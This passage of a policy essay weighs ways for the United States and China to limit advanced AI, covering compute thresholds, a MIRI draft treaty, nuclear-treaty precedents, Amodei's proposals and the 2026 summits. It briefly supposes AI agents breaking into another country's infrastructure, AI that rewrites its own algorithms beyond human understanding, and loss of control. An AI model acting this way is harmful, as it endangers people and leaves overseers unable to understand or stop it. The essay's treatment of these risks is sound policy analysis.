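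Better algorithms are the hardest thing to verify. A researcher can carry an idea across a border in her head, and that idea can make every existing chip more useful. At the rate of improvement in the earlier example, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years, so a fixed limit on computing power would gradually stop restraining anyone.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* warns that a system that keeps rewriting its own algorithms may become impossible for people to understand. This is a serious objection to rules that depend on judging how dangerous each model is. It matters less for limits on chips or electricity, which inspectors can apply without understanding the model.

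### A draft treaty with a low ceiling

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty in 2025 to address these problems. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of superintelligence until it could proceed safely, while people kept access to current, safe AI applications.

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban using more than 10²³ operations to further train an existing model. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would come under supervision.

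At the speed assumed in the table, 16 unsupervised chips would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. Anyone cheating would therefore have to combine many small groups of chips, which would be slower and easier to notice. The limit is about a thousandth of the computing power used to train today's leading models, which leaves a wide margin for algorithms to improve. The draft also restricts dangerous research, because better algorithms would otherwise eventually use up that margin.

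Such a treaty would deal with followers more thoroughly than the other options, since nobody could legally train a system at the leader's level. But companies that have promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power could no longer train the models they expected to pay for it. Supervision would also extend to thousands of small sites, including university laboratories and ordinary businesses. The ban on research would be the hardest part to police, for the same reason that algorithms are hard to verify.

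Whether this is worth it depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks the next few generations of AI have a large chance of killing everyone could reasonably accept all of it, while someone who expects mainly cyberattacks and lost jobs probably would not. Neither government has shown any sign of accepting terms this strict.

### What happened in 1946 and 1963

In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would run the most dangerous activities, including uranium mining, and inspect the rest. No great power could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working.

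The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, with the bombs destroyed before inspections began, and refused to give up its veto. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Stalin might have rejected any terms, because his scientists were already building a bomb. But the plan would have required the follower to open its territory to inspectors while the leader still had its monopoly, which gave him an easy reason to refuse.

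American proposals to China have a similar weakness. Amodei wants cooperation on safety while the United States is "holding the line on export controls". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called his September essay a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. A staged exchange might be easier to accept. For example, each time China opened another large data centre to inspectors, the United States could open one of its own and license a fixed number of chips. If either side cheated, the other would lose only what it had conceded in that stage.

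The partial test ban of August 1963 succeeded by leaving out what the parties could not verify. Countries could detect one another's nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater from a distance, but could not reliably distinguish underground tests from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. They failed to agree, so they left underground tests out of the ban.

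The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did not stop the arms race. Testing moved underground, and the United States conducted most of its nuclear tests after signing. A limit on very large training runs could similarly push AI developers towards better algorithms and many smaller runs, though it would still make their work slower and more expensive.

France and China did not sign the 1963 test ban treaty, and China exploded its first bomb the following year. An AI agreement between only two countries would similarly leave out any third country with enough chips. This is a reason to combine a treaty with export controls on countries that don't join. Such controls would be easier to impose if both Washington and Beijing supported them.

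### Amodei's four levels of cooperation

Amodei proposes approaching China at four levels of ambition, which The New Indian Express describes as ranging from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The level just below a pause is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. In support of this limit, he cites the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missile launchers.

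Two governments would give up little by agreeing to ban AI models that help people make biological weapons, because neither benefits if a terrorist causes a pandemic. Each could test its own companies' models and share the results without revealing how the models work. Neither could fully verify the other's compliance, but a government that secretly allowed such a model would endanger its own population.

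The speed limit is much harder to verify. Satellites could count missile silos, but nothing comparable can measure how fast a laboratory is improving its algorithms. A cap on chips or electricity would be easier to check, though developers could partly get around it with better algorithms. The New Indian Express notes that Amodei concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable". A full pause, which Amodei opposes, might also be easier to verify than a speed limit, since inspectors could look for any large training run instead of judging how fast one was progressing.

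### What the United States and China have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

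The channel could be useful even if neither side slows down. If one country's AI agents broke into the other's infrastructure, officials could use it to explain that nobody had ordered an attack and to help stop the agents. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who will answer at each end. A stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion and a market crash would each need different people to respond. An official who receives a warning must also be able to reach the company responsible within minutes, since software can spread faster than diplomats usually work.

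The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department published its rule on remote access. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Xi called on both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). State media have an interest in making him sound responsible, but American negotiators can try to hold him to his words.

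American officials have also kept their aims modest. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he believes the United States is ahead, but Chan considers an arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

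The Center for American Progress argued before the September talks that the two governments should discuss loss of control and how to moderate the speed of development, even though no treaty would follow. The Institute for Progress wants them to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures and guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. These aims are realistic because neither government would have to promise a limit yet.

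Preparing early matters because verification tools can take years to build, and AI may advance too quickly to leave that much time. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a forum post, predicts that a president will have to choose a policy in an emergency, using whatever tools already exist. If engineers have not tested the verification tools by then, a president who wants an agreement with China will have to take its word or give up on the agreement. Each government could start by letting the other's engineers into one civilian data centre in its country to count the chips and try to work out what they are computing.
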